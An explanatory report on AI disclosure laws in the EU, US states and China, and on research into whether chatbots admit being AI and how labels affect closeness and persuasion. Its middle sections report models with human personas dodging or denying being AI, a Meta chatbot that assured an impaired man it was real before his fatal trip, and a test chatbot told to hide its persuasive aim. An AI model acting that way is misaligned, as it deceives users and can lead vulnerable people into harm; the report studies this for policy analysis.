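Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that it informs them they are dealing with an AI. Providers are companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. The rule covers companion chatbots, AI that writes emails or posts on social networks, and free and open-source systems. It also applies to foreign providers if people in the EU use what their systems produce.

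The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them. The notice must be easy to see and understand, and reach the person by the first interaction. A banner or an opening message is enough, but not a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, or a vague word like "assistant".

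The Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough in most cases. Where people may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions, it says periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary", but doesn't say how often. It also reads EU law as already requiring an AI to disclose what it is when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it.

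The Act makes an exception where it would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission wants to limit this to cases where there is almost no doubt. It also holds that providers can't rely on the exception if the public can use the system, because the public includes children, elderly people and people with disabilities who may find it harder to recognize an AI. That leaves cases such as coding assistants sold only to professional programmers, or characters in a single-player video game. An app with "AI girlfriend" in its name would probably still need a notice, because anyone can download it.

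The Commission has good reason to be strict, because people can know that chatbots exist and still not recognise one when it writes to them, as in Gressel's seven-day experiment. But under a strict rule, people also see notices they don't need and stop reading them. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and asks providers to keep notices in proportion.

Two further exemptions allow an AI to go undisclosed. Public authorities may use an undisclosed AI to investigate crime, for example as an undercover agent, if a law authorises this and includes safeguards. Researchers also need not disclose AI systems built solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like Gressel's would therefore probably be exempt in Europe, although research ethics rules would still apply.

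### California

The BOT Act makes it unlawful to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The Act applies only if the bot's user is also trying to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to prompt a commercial transaction or influence a vote. According to California State Assembly staff, anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) shows that a bill to amend the Act stalled in committee in August 2025.

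California's newer law, SB 243, directly regulates companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines them as AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot was human. For adults, the law sets no time for this notice and doesn't require the operator to repeat it. An earlier draft required a notice for every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that, according to the California State Assembly.

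Whether the law requires a notice depends on what the reasonable person is assumed to have seen. If they see only the messages, almost any good chatbot should need one, since interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study often took an AI with a persona for the human. If they also see the app's name and advertising, hardly any companion openly sold as AI would need one. The second reading seems more natural because a real user sees all of this. On that reading, an adult who downloads an AI companion in California may lawfully never get a notice.

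California's AB 1609, signed in 2026, requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot, according to *California Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

SB 243 requires disclosure in every case for users whom the operator knows to be minors. It also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. However, a law that the governor signed in September 2026 replaces these provisions with broader child-safety duties, including a notice repeated "periodically" during long sessions. The new duties start on 1 July 2027. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text. If the old provisions are deleted on 1 January 2027, there could be six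 months in which no California law requires reminders for minors.

### New York

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, is more specific about timing. Operators must give a notice at the start of any interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice isn't required more than once a day. Each notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human" (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025).

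A separate bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required every notice to describe the companion as a computer program "unable to feel human emotion", in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. The enacted law kept the bill's three-hour interval but doesn't require this statement. The legislature therefore dropped the part of the notice most likely to tell companion users something they didn't already accept. However, some researchers consider it an open question whether an AI could have feelings, and a legislature might hesitate to make companies state the answer as fact.

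The definition of a companion is also narrow. According to AGORA's archive copy of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), the system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A chatbot that remembers everything but asks about feelings only when the user brings them up could fall outside the law.

### Other states

Twelve US states have passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

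All 12 laws require some form of disclosure and a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Some require a notice only at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices during long conversations. Tobey and colleagues describe disclosure as a duty in every state, which slightly overstates California's rule for adults. All the laws except New York's and Rhode Island's give minors extra protection. Washington's law goes furthest on identity. It requires providers to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

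A separate group of at least eight states has laws on chatbots that offer mental health care. Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI before the first use, when a user returns after more than seven days away, and whenever a user asks. The law is unusual in repeating the notice after an absence, when the user might have forgotten it, rather than after long use.

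More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The federal GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would require a notice at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that.

### China

China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

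If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must also display pop-up reminders that the content is AI-generated, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The law firm's summary lists a second reminder for these users, shown after every two consecutive hours of chatting, that tells them how long they have been chatting.

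This could reach someone who has become deeply attached while chatting for only half an hour a day, which no timer would detect. But the provider has to monitor private conversations for signs of attachment and decide what counts as excessive, when attached users may be its best customers.

### How many notices would a regular user see?

Suppose someone chats with an AI companion in one 40-minute session a day for 90 days, a total of 60 hours. If the law requires a notice at the start of each session, they get 90 notices. If it requires one every three hours and counts time across sessions, they get 20. If the count restarts with each session, they get none, because no session lasts three hours.

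| Law | When a notice is due | Notices in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| EU, on the Commission's reading | Before the first interaction or at the start of each session, with reminders likely for companions | 1 or 90, plus reminders at no fixed interval |
| New York | At the start of an interaction, up to once a day, and every three hours if it continues | 90 |
| California, adults | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | None for a product that is plainly an AI, otherwise at least 1 |
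| California, known minors (SB 243) | At a time the law doesn't specify, and every three hours if the interaction continues | At least 1 |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Before first use, after seven days away, and on request | 1, plus any the user asks for |
| China | At a time the summary doesn't specify, and after two consecutive hours for dependent users | At least 1, but none from the two-hour rule |

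None of these laws seems to support the clock that produces 20 notices. China's rule refers to "consecutive" hours. California's and New York's refer to "continuing" interactions without defining an interaction. New York also excuses operators from giving the opening notice more than once a day, which makes sense only if a user can have several interactions in a day. The clock must therefore restart with each interaction, although a lawyer could argue that a three-month companionship is one continuing interaction.

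The EU guidelines are unclear about how often a provider must disclose that a person is talking to an AI. Under one passage, a single notice before the AI's first interaction with a particular person is usually enough, but under another, the notice should appear at least once at the start of an interactive session. A cautious provider would show it at the start of every session, which would also be simplest to program.

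Repeating the notice every three hours therefore reaches people who chat for very long stretches, but not people who chat regularly for less time. Someone who chats for seven hours in New York gets the opening notice and two more. Judy's two hours a night with her scammer would never have triggered a repeat notice. Whether the extra notices would do any good depends on the evidence about reminders.

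These rules fit letters even less well, because it is unclear when a session begins if each side writes every few days. One of the Commission's examples is an email from an AI agent with a label at the top. Labeling every email this way seems a sensible rule for correspondence, since the reader would see the disclosure whenever they heard from the AI.

### General assistants used for company

Many people who use AI for companionship use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. New York's law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its assistant, regardless of how customers use it.

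California's exclusion is narrower, because it covers only bots used solely for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* nevertheless predicts continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products. The law firm ZwillGen reads the law as covering any AI system that can serve a user's social or emotional needs. That reading fits the text better, since a general assistant plainly has other uses. Coverage hardly matters for disclosure. California requires no notice either way, because an adult who opens ChatGPT knows that it is an AI. Coverage matters more for the law's other duties, such as the suicide-prevention procedure.

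China's rules exclude work assistants and question-and-answer services, so it is similarly unclear whether they cover a work assistant that someone confides in every evening. In the United States, the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, according to Tobey and colleagues. This avoids much of the problem, though these laws also make exceptions for business uses. The EU's Article 50(1) avoids the problem entirely because it doesn't depend on what people use the AI for.

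### AI agents that write to other people

The EU has the clearest rule on AI agents. According to the European Commission, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. For example, an agent that emails a landlord about a flat would have to disclose that it is an AI and name the prospective tenant. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to do so.

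Responsibility falls on the provider because the Act largely exempts private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who tells their agent to pose as them when it writes to a cousin probably isn't breaking the Act, but the provider may be if it built an agent that follows such an instruction. The guidelines don't explicitly address this case, which could become common as more people let agents handle their email.

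American laws on AI companions do little to protect a landlord or cousin who receives email from someone's AI agent. New York's law protects the "user", defined as a person who uses an AI companion, and the recipient isn't using one. An assistant that manages email may not even count as a companion. The BOT Act could apply if an agent were selling its owner's car and the owner meant to deceive buyers, but it wouldn't cover emails about family news.

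### People who pass off AI messages as their own

Article 50 does not require a dating-app user who copies ChatGPT's replies into a chat to disclose this, because the use is personal and the match is not interacting directly with the AI. The Commission excludes AI text that a human has "properly reviewed and sent" as the main correspondent. It applies the same reasoning to customer service staff who use AI to help them write, so it would presumably also exclude a therapist who used ChatGPT to draft a condolence message.

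The Commission warns companies against using the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. This could matter for the agencies that answer OnlyFans messages. The subscriber should get a notice if a bot replies by itself, but none is due if a paid chatter reads each suggestion, corrects any mistakes and sends it. Many cases will probably fall in between, as when a worker approves hundreds of suggestions an hour and barely looks at them. It is hard to call that proper review, but a regulator would need the agency's records to prove that it was inadequate.

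Article 50(2) of the Act could also help. It requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text their systems generate, except for standard editing such as correcting grammar. For systems that were on the market before 2 August, providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. In principle, a suspicious match could check a message for the mark, if they have the right tool and the mark survives copying. The Act's visible labelling rule for AI-written text doesn't cover private messages, because it applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

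### Criminals

Disclosure laws have little direct effect on romance scammers, who are already committing a more serious crime and have a strong incentive not to disclose the AI. A group running an AI persona from Myanmar would count as a provider under the EU's rule if it targeted Europeans, but a fine has no effect if nobody can identify the people responsible.

The rules could make scams harder by binding the companies whose tools scammers use, but only where those tools are finished AI systems. Article 50 does not apply to the general-purpose models underneath, and the Commission only encourages the developers of those models to build in disclosure. A scammer who adds a persona to an open-source model therefore gets a tool with no legally required label.

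Disclosure laws could also help the operators who ignore them. If honest companies label their AIs, people may come to assume that a correspondent without a label is human. The effect may be small, since people mostly assume this already.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

The maximum penalties differ widely. In the EU, a company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a companion start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities.

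In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator that gave no notices for 90 days could owe $1.35 million. In China, the largest fine is RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), roughly two days of New York's maximum penalty. It applies if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

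California relies on private lawsuits to enforce SB 243. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This could be expensive for an operator with a million users, but each user who sued would have to show that the violation had injured them. Someone who believed for months that a chatbot was a woman in California could plausibly show this, but it would be much harder for someone who had known all along that it was a chatbot.

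Enforcement against AI companies has so far relied mainly on older laws about consumer protection, privacy and wrongful death. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* says the alleged deception concerned the product's safety, not whether it was human.

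In the same month, 40 attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial characters. Several states had already investigated the company for possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general want safeguards for users' private conversations if the business is sold. Even users who were notified every day that they were writing to an AI would not have learned from those notices who might later own their conversations.

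*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists other cases against companion companies, including a €5 million privacy fine in Italy for Replika and settlements in five wrongful-death cases. No public case, including these, appears to rest on a companion disclosure law yet. The laws are new, and prosecutors have more serious harms to pursue than a missing label. An operator that gets a warning letter can also add a banner the same afternoon, so many violations may never reach a court.

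## Do AI systems say what they are when asked?

Most AI models say they are AIs when asked, unless the operator has given them a human persona. With a persona, many dodge the question or claim to be human, and if the operator forbids disclosure, they almost never disclose. The main evidence comes from Gausen and colleagues, who tested six text models in the paper that proposed disclosure on request.

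### What counts as asking?

The proposal requires an AI to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its identity, but not when they ask about a role it is playing. Gausen and colleagues also classified some less obvious questions.

| Kind of question | Example | Must the AI disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Are you human?" | Yes |
| A reality check during role-play | "You're still an AI, right?" | Yes, and it may then offer to resume the role |
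| Pressure to claim to be human | The user insists that the AI is a woman, then asks if it is an AI | Yes |
| Role | "Are you a woman?" | No |
| Questions that imply a human life | "What was your childhood like?" | No |

People who believe their correspondent is human are more likely to ask about its childhood than whether it is an AI, and an AI could invent a childhood without breaking the rule. It could also answer yes to "Are you a woman?", even though most people would take that to mean a human woman. If Ivana was a program, the rule would have allowed her letters about her mother.

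The rule can also interrupt people who don't want to be told. Someone writing a story in which a detective questions a suspected android may want the android to lie, but a model that applied the rule literally would break off the story to say it is an AI. That seems a minor drawback, since the user can resume the story a moment later.

Gausen and colleagues considered a simpler version, in which a fixed phrase such as "AI alert" would always produce a disclosure. They decided against it because people would have to know the phrase, an English phrase would be less useful to people who don't speak English, and anyone who wanted to disable the disclosure would know which words to train the model to ignore.

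### What the models answered

Each model answered 20 versions of the identity question under 35 sets of operator instructions, ten times per combination, for a total of 7,000 answers. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its classifications matched those of human markers on 198 of 200 samples.

| What the operator asked for | Answers per model | Share that disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful assistant | 1,000 | Nearly all, for most models |
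| A human persona | 2,000 | Under half, for most models |
| A persona that always stays in character | 2,000 | Lower still |
| A persona that must not admit to being an AI | 2,000 | Under 1.5%, for every model |

EVI, a model from the company Hume, disclosed that it was an AI far less often than the other plain assistants. EVI and GPT-4o also take spoken questions, and GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text.

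The second row is probably the most worrying for text relationships. An operator who gives a chatbot a name, an age and some hobbies has not asked it to deceive anyone, and a companion chatbot is hard to build without these details. Yet in most of the models, the details alone lowered disclosure from nearly 100% to under half. A company could therefore sell a companion that denies being an AI without intending it to.

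The figures don't show how often the models lied outright, because the researchers counted evasive answers as failures too. One model claimed to be a "completely human friend", while another replied that the question was "kinda deep for me". An evasive answer might make a suspicious person more suspicious, but someone already fond of their correspondent may just find it funny.

The researchers also tried adding an instruction to disclose whenever someone asks, but disclosure stayed below 25% when the operator's ban was still in place. Similarly, Gressel and colleagues got no disclosures in 300 answers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models given a scammer's persona.

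Because operators could suppress disclosure so easily, the argument for relying on a model's own answers depends on what better training might achieve. Gausen and colleagues suggest rewarding honest answers during training, including disclosure in the principles a model learns from, and training models to resist instructions that suppress it. A developer could also add a filter that catches false answers before they reach the user.

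All of these have drawbacks. A model rewarded for disclosure might start announcing that it is an AI when nobody has asked, and people can find ways around filters. Four of the six models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them. Better training would help with companies that are careless about personas and scammers who use whatever is convenient, but it wouldn't stop a criminal group with a competent engineer.

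### How far do these results apply?

Every test consisted of a single question, in English, with no conversation before it. In a long text relationship, the question might come after months of messages in which the model has been playing a person. That history could make the model more likely to stay in that role. But a user who has been voicing doubts for a week gives the model more reason to take the question seriously. These tests can't show which effect is stronger.

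Some of the 20 questions were also worded in ways few people would use with a girlfriend, such as "Is this dialogue with a human-like algorithm?" None was "Are you real?", which is probably closer to what someone in love would write.

All six models came out before 2026, as did the three that Gressel and colleagues tested, and no comparable test of models released in 2026 seems to be public. Gressel and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in August 2025, so the companies have had time to improve their models. Claude Opus 5's results in Anthropic's simulated romance scams may reflect some progress, but they don't show how often the model says it is an AI when asked. The safest conclusion is that models could not be relied on to disclose this in 2025, and that nobody outside the companies has shown whether this has changed.

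### What do the developers' own rules allow?

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which operators and users can't change, from defaults, which they can. Honesty was a default in the October 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI (2025) wrote that a model should not mislead users, operators or third parties, but that this principle could be "overridden by explicit instructions" from an operator or a user.

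One of its examples concerns a bot called Fred, whose operator wants to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks about this, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". This answer is untrue about the model but still discloses that Fred is a bot, so the example doesn't settle whether a model may claim to be human. The wording of the rule allows that claim if the operator explicitly tells the model to make it. OpenAI added that an operator who uses a model to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, which leaves the company to deal with the operator afterwards.

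That version also stated that nobody could override the honesty principle implicitly. A model that denies being an AI merely because it has a human name would therefore break the rule, while one that obeys an explicit ban would arguably follow it. By this standard, the low disclosure rates for simple personas were a failure of training, which more training on the same rule would fix. The rates below 1.5% were roughly what the rule allowed, so more training on it would not fix them.

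OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, organising it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), says this means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", but doesn't mention being truthful about what the model is.

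The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". Users and operators can still explicitly override the principles at the authority level that honesty had in 2025. An operator can therefore probably still tell an OpenAI model to pose as a human, and the model would not violate the Spec by complying.

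OpenAI's models don't always follow the company's Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe (2026) published tests that measure how well the models follow it. But a high score wouldn't guarantee disclosure, because a model can follow the Spec by obeying an operator's ban on disclosure.

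Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. Operators may give Claude another name and personality, but they can't switch this rule off. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the document as a crucial part of how the company trains its models.

Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that the document covers the main Claude models available to the public, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the constitution. The two tests described above can't show whether it does, because Gausen and colleagues didn't test a Claude model, and the Claude model that Gressel and colleagues used came out almost a year before the constitution.

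For text relationships, Anthropic's rule seems the better of the two. Operators have legitimate reasons to want a convincing human persona, such as training call-centre staff on simulated customers. But the staff know the customers are simulated, so they have little reason to ask sincerely, and a truthful answer would do the operator almost no harm if they did. Because the rule covers only sincere questions, it also protects fiction better than a rule triggered by particular words. The rule's weakness is that the model has to judge whether a question is sincere, and a worried person gets a false answer if the model wrongly decides they are playing along.

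### A labelled chatbot that insisted it was real

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, died after setting out to meet a chatbot. A stroke had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. According to a Reuters investigation published that August, he had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a version of a persona that Meta had created with the model Kendall Jenner. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that she was real, invited him to her flat in New York and gave him an address. His family feared that someone was planning to rob him, but couldn't persuade him to stay. He fell while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

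Meta had labelled the chat with a line at the top stating that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. After that, the only information about what Billie was came from the chatbot's own messages. A person who has seen one impersonal notice and many affectionate assurances to the contrary has some reason to believe the assurances, especially if they can't remember the notice.

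Disclosure on request is meant to prevent this kind of failure. Gausen and colleagues would presumably treat "Are you real?" as a reality check, which requires the AI to drop the role and say that it is an AI. A chatbot could still evade the question by claiming to be "real" in the sense that it exists. A rule that covered only questions containing the words "AI" or "human" might not have helped Wongbandue.

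It is uncertain whether an honest answer would have saved him. His daughter told Reuters that he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting in New York if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. But he was badly confused and might have forgotten or ignored a truthful answer, as he ignored his family. His is also a single, extreme case, so it can't show how often labelled chatbots claim to be real or how many users believe them.

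The chatbot doesn't seem to have broken Meta's rules. Reuters obtained the company's internal standards for chatbot behaviour and found nothing in them that barred a chatbot from telling users it was real or suggesting a meeting. Meta had built a flirtatious human persona and had no rule against claiming to be real, which was enough to produce a false answer without a ban on disclosure.

### What do personal agents tell the people they write to?

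OpenAI and Meta now offer the public AI agents called Dots and Muse. Dots can send email from a user's connected account, so a message may arrive from a familiar address with no sign that an AI wrote it. There seems to be no public test of whether either agent tells recipients that it is an AI, unprompted or when asked.

OpenAI's honesty principle offers recipients some protection, because the 2025 version covered third parties as well as users. But that version defined lying by omission in terms of what would change "the user's understanding of the truth". If an agent writes to a landlord without mentioning that it is an AI, its user already knows the omitted fact. The user could also tell the agent not to disclose it. Another rule in that version required a model to consider whether a recipient was trustworthy before sending them private information, but that protects the user rather than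 the recipient.

The value that OpenAI calls "care" in the 2026 revision may help recipients more. According to Newsroom America, it includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following social and professional norms. But people have yet to agree on the norms. Secretaries have long written letters for their employers to sign, and few people would object to an agent that rearranges a dental appointment in its user's name, but most would probably feel differently about one that writes a condolence letter.

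Disclosure on request is also harder to apply here, because the recipient thinks the user is writing. A cousin who suspects something would probably ask "Did you write this yourself?" rather than "Are you an AI?" The categories that Gausen and colleagues propose don't cover questions about authorship. If the agent answers yes in the user's name, it deceives the cousin without having directly denied being an AI. An agent could avoid this by leaving such questions for its user to answer, though some users would lie. The EU's approach, under which an agent discloses itself without being asked, would suit recipients better.

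### People who never think to ask

If only one in ten people who unknowingly correspond with an AI ever asks whether it is one, disclosure on request can inform at most a tenth of them, even if every model answers truthfully. Nobody knows the real share, but it is probably small. Most people assume that a correspondent is human, and those who become suspicious may not ask because the question would insult a real person.

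Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the people at greatest risk may be the least likely to ask. Their example is a fake kidnapping in which criminals demand a ransom using a copy of a relative's voice, and a parent who hears a child in danger isn't thinking about AI. Gausen and colleagues argue that the rule would still make deception harder, because criminals would have to either risk being asked or work to suppress the answer. Suppressing it took trivial effort with the models they tested, so their argument depends on developers making that much harder.

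If AIs rarely disclose what they are when asked, a denial is little evidence that a correspondent is human. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 correspondents are hidden AIs, and that someone asks all 10,000. If operators have forbidden disclosure and the AIs disclose 1.5% of the time, three will disclose, 197 will deny it or dodge the question, and the 9,800 people will truthfully say they are human. A correspondent who hasn't disclosed being an AI then has about a 2% chance of being one (197 out of 9,997), almost the same as before anyone asked. If the AIs disclosed 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 0.2% (20 out of 9,820).

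Given the rates found in these tests, a denial should not reassure anyone, but people still find denials reassuring. In the seven-day experiment, the volunteer who asked his partner about AI believed the answer, became more confident in a false belief, and went on to enjoy the friendship.

If most AIs reliably disclose what they are, the public may learn to trust their answers, and a scammer's retrained model could then be more convincing when it claims to be human. This isn't a good reason to let ordinary chatbots lie, since far more people use them than will ever meet a retrained one. Gausen and colleagues suggest campaigns that encourage people to ask whether they are talking to an AI. Such a campaign would need to explain that a denial proves very little, even though an admission is good evidence of an AI.

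## Does an AI label change how people respond in a single conversation?

With a label, even people who would never think to ask learn that they are writing to an AI. In a single conversation, people who believe their partner is an AI usually feel a little less close to it and less cared for by it. But its arguments tend to persuade them about as well as if they thought a human had written them.

### Fifteen minutes with a stranger

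In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany complete a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends procedure. Each student answered eight questions and, after each answer, read their partner's answer to the same question. Some students got small-talk questions, while others got personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship. At the end, they rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to largely overlapping.

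Half the answers came from six students who had written them earlier in a laboratory. The other half came from Google's PaLM 2, which had generated six fictional students in February 2024 and answered as each of them. There was no live partner, but the website added short random delays to make the exchange seem live. The researchers excluded six people who doubted that it was.

When everyone thought the partner was human, the AI's answers to the personal questions produced more closeness than the human answers (averages of 4.48 and 3.85, p = 0.028). The difference was fairly small, at about 0.36 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In small talk, the human answers averaged higher (4.33 versus 3.82), but this could be chance (p = 0.091).

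Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to self-disclosure. They used software to score each partner's answers by the share of words about oneself, emotions and other people. On the personal questions, the AI's answers averaged 38 and the human answers averaged 32. Students felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher (r = 0.24), and they confided slightly more when the answers came from the AI. The researchers suggest that people hold back because a listener might react coldly or misuse what they say, whereas an AI doesn't face these risks.

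The human writers also had reason to hold back, because the researchers had told them that someone in the same room would read their answers and had asked them to spend no more than 90 seconds on each. People with more time, writing to a stranger far away, might confide more. The self-disclosure explanation also rests on only 12 sets of answers, and the experiment didn't vary self-disclosure separately from the answers' other features.

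To test the label, the researchers told another group of students that their partner was an AI, which was true for about half of them. These students got the same personal questions and the same answers. Their average closeness was 3.72, compared with 4.17 for students who thought the partner was human (p = 0.028, d about 0.25). The label accounted for 1.5% of the variation in closeness.

| Who wrote the answers | Average closeness, labelled human | Average closeness, labelled AI |
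|---|---|---|
| A human | 3.85 | About 3.7 |
| An AI | 4.48 | About 3.7 |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the averages in the paper. They suggest that a truthful label lowered closeness to the AI by about 0.7 points, which removed the AI's lead over the human writers. The paper's full title includes the words "but only when labelled as human". However, the test of whether the label affected AI and human answers differently was not significant (p = 0.155), so the evidence for that "only" is weak.

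Students still grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI. Their ratings rose by 1.03 points over the eight questions, compared with 1.21 points for those who thought the partner was human. Subtracting these gains from the final averages shows that about 0.27 of the 0.45-point gap existed before the personal questions began, when the students knew little more than the partner's name, age, home town and subject. The label therefore seems to have reduced how close students felt at the start more than it slowed the growth of closeness.

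The pre-written answers limit what this experiment can show about real conversations. Neither kind of partner could react to what the student wrote, and attentive replies are much of what builds trust in a text relationship. PaLM 2 is also more than three years old. A current model that replied to each message would probably create more closeness than these answers did, but it is hard to guess whether a label would then reduce that closeness more or less than it did here. All the participants were aged 18 to 35, and the researchers matched them with partners of the same gender to study friendship, not romance.

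### A label that told people nothing new

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested persuasion with 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that this was its goal.

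The researchers divided people into three groups. The first saw an ordinary chat window with no label. The second saw a card for at least ten seconds saying that their chat partner was an AI chatbot, not a person, and then a banner with the same message above and below the chat. The third got intent disclosure, which means telling people what the AI is, what it has been instructed to achieve, and for whom. Their card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and warned that it had been told not to admit it was trying to persuade them.

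| | No label | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Share who said they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Share who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| How deceived they felt, from 1 to 7 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to 2. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects, so this is stronger evidence against a meaningful difference than a non-significant result alone would be. The label didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it either.

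Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group also said they had talked to an AI, and 30% of them remembered seeing a label that wasn't there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think people could tell from the chatbot's polished, fact-filled replies.

Intent disclosure roughly halved the shift in opinion, which was 6.8 points smaller than with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). About a fifth of this group didn't correctly recall the extra information, and the researchers estimate that the effect on those who absorbed it was nearer 8.6 points. People who saw the disclosure thought of more counterarguments, rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, but they did not get significantly angrier.

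The researchers explain this with the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from marketing research that people resist more once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. The result also fits Levine's truth-default theory, in which an obvious motive for lying is one of the triggers of suspicion. An AI label gives no such motive. Everyone in the experiment knew the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so people in the first two groups could have inferred the motive, but many apparently gave it little thought.

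*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who got a strong warning that a chatbot was politically biased later rated it as less persuasive (d = 0.31) and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (d = 0.10). Like intent disclosure, a bias warning tells people why they may want to discount what they read, though the two aren't the same.

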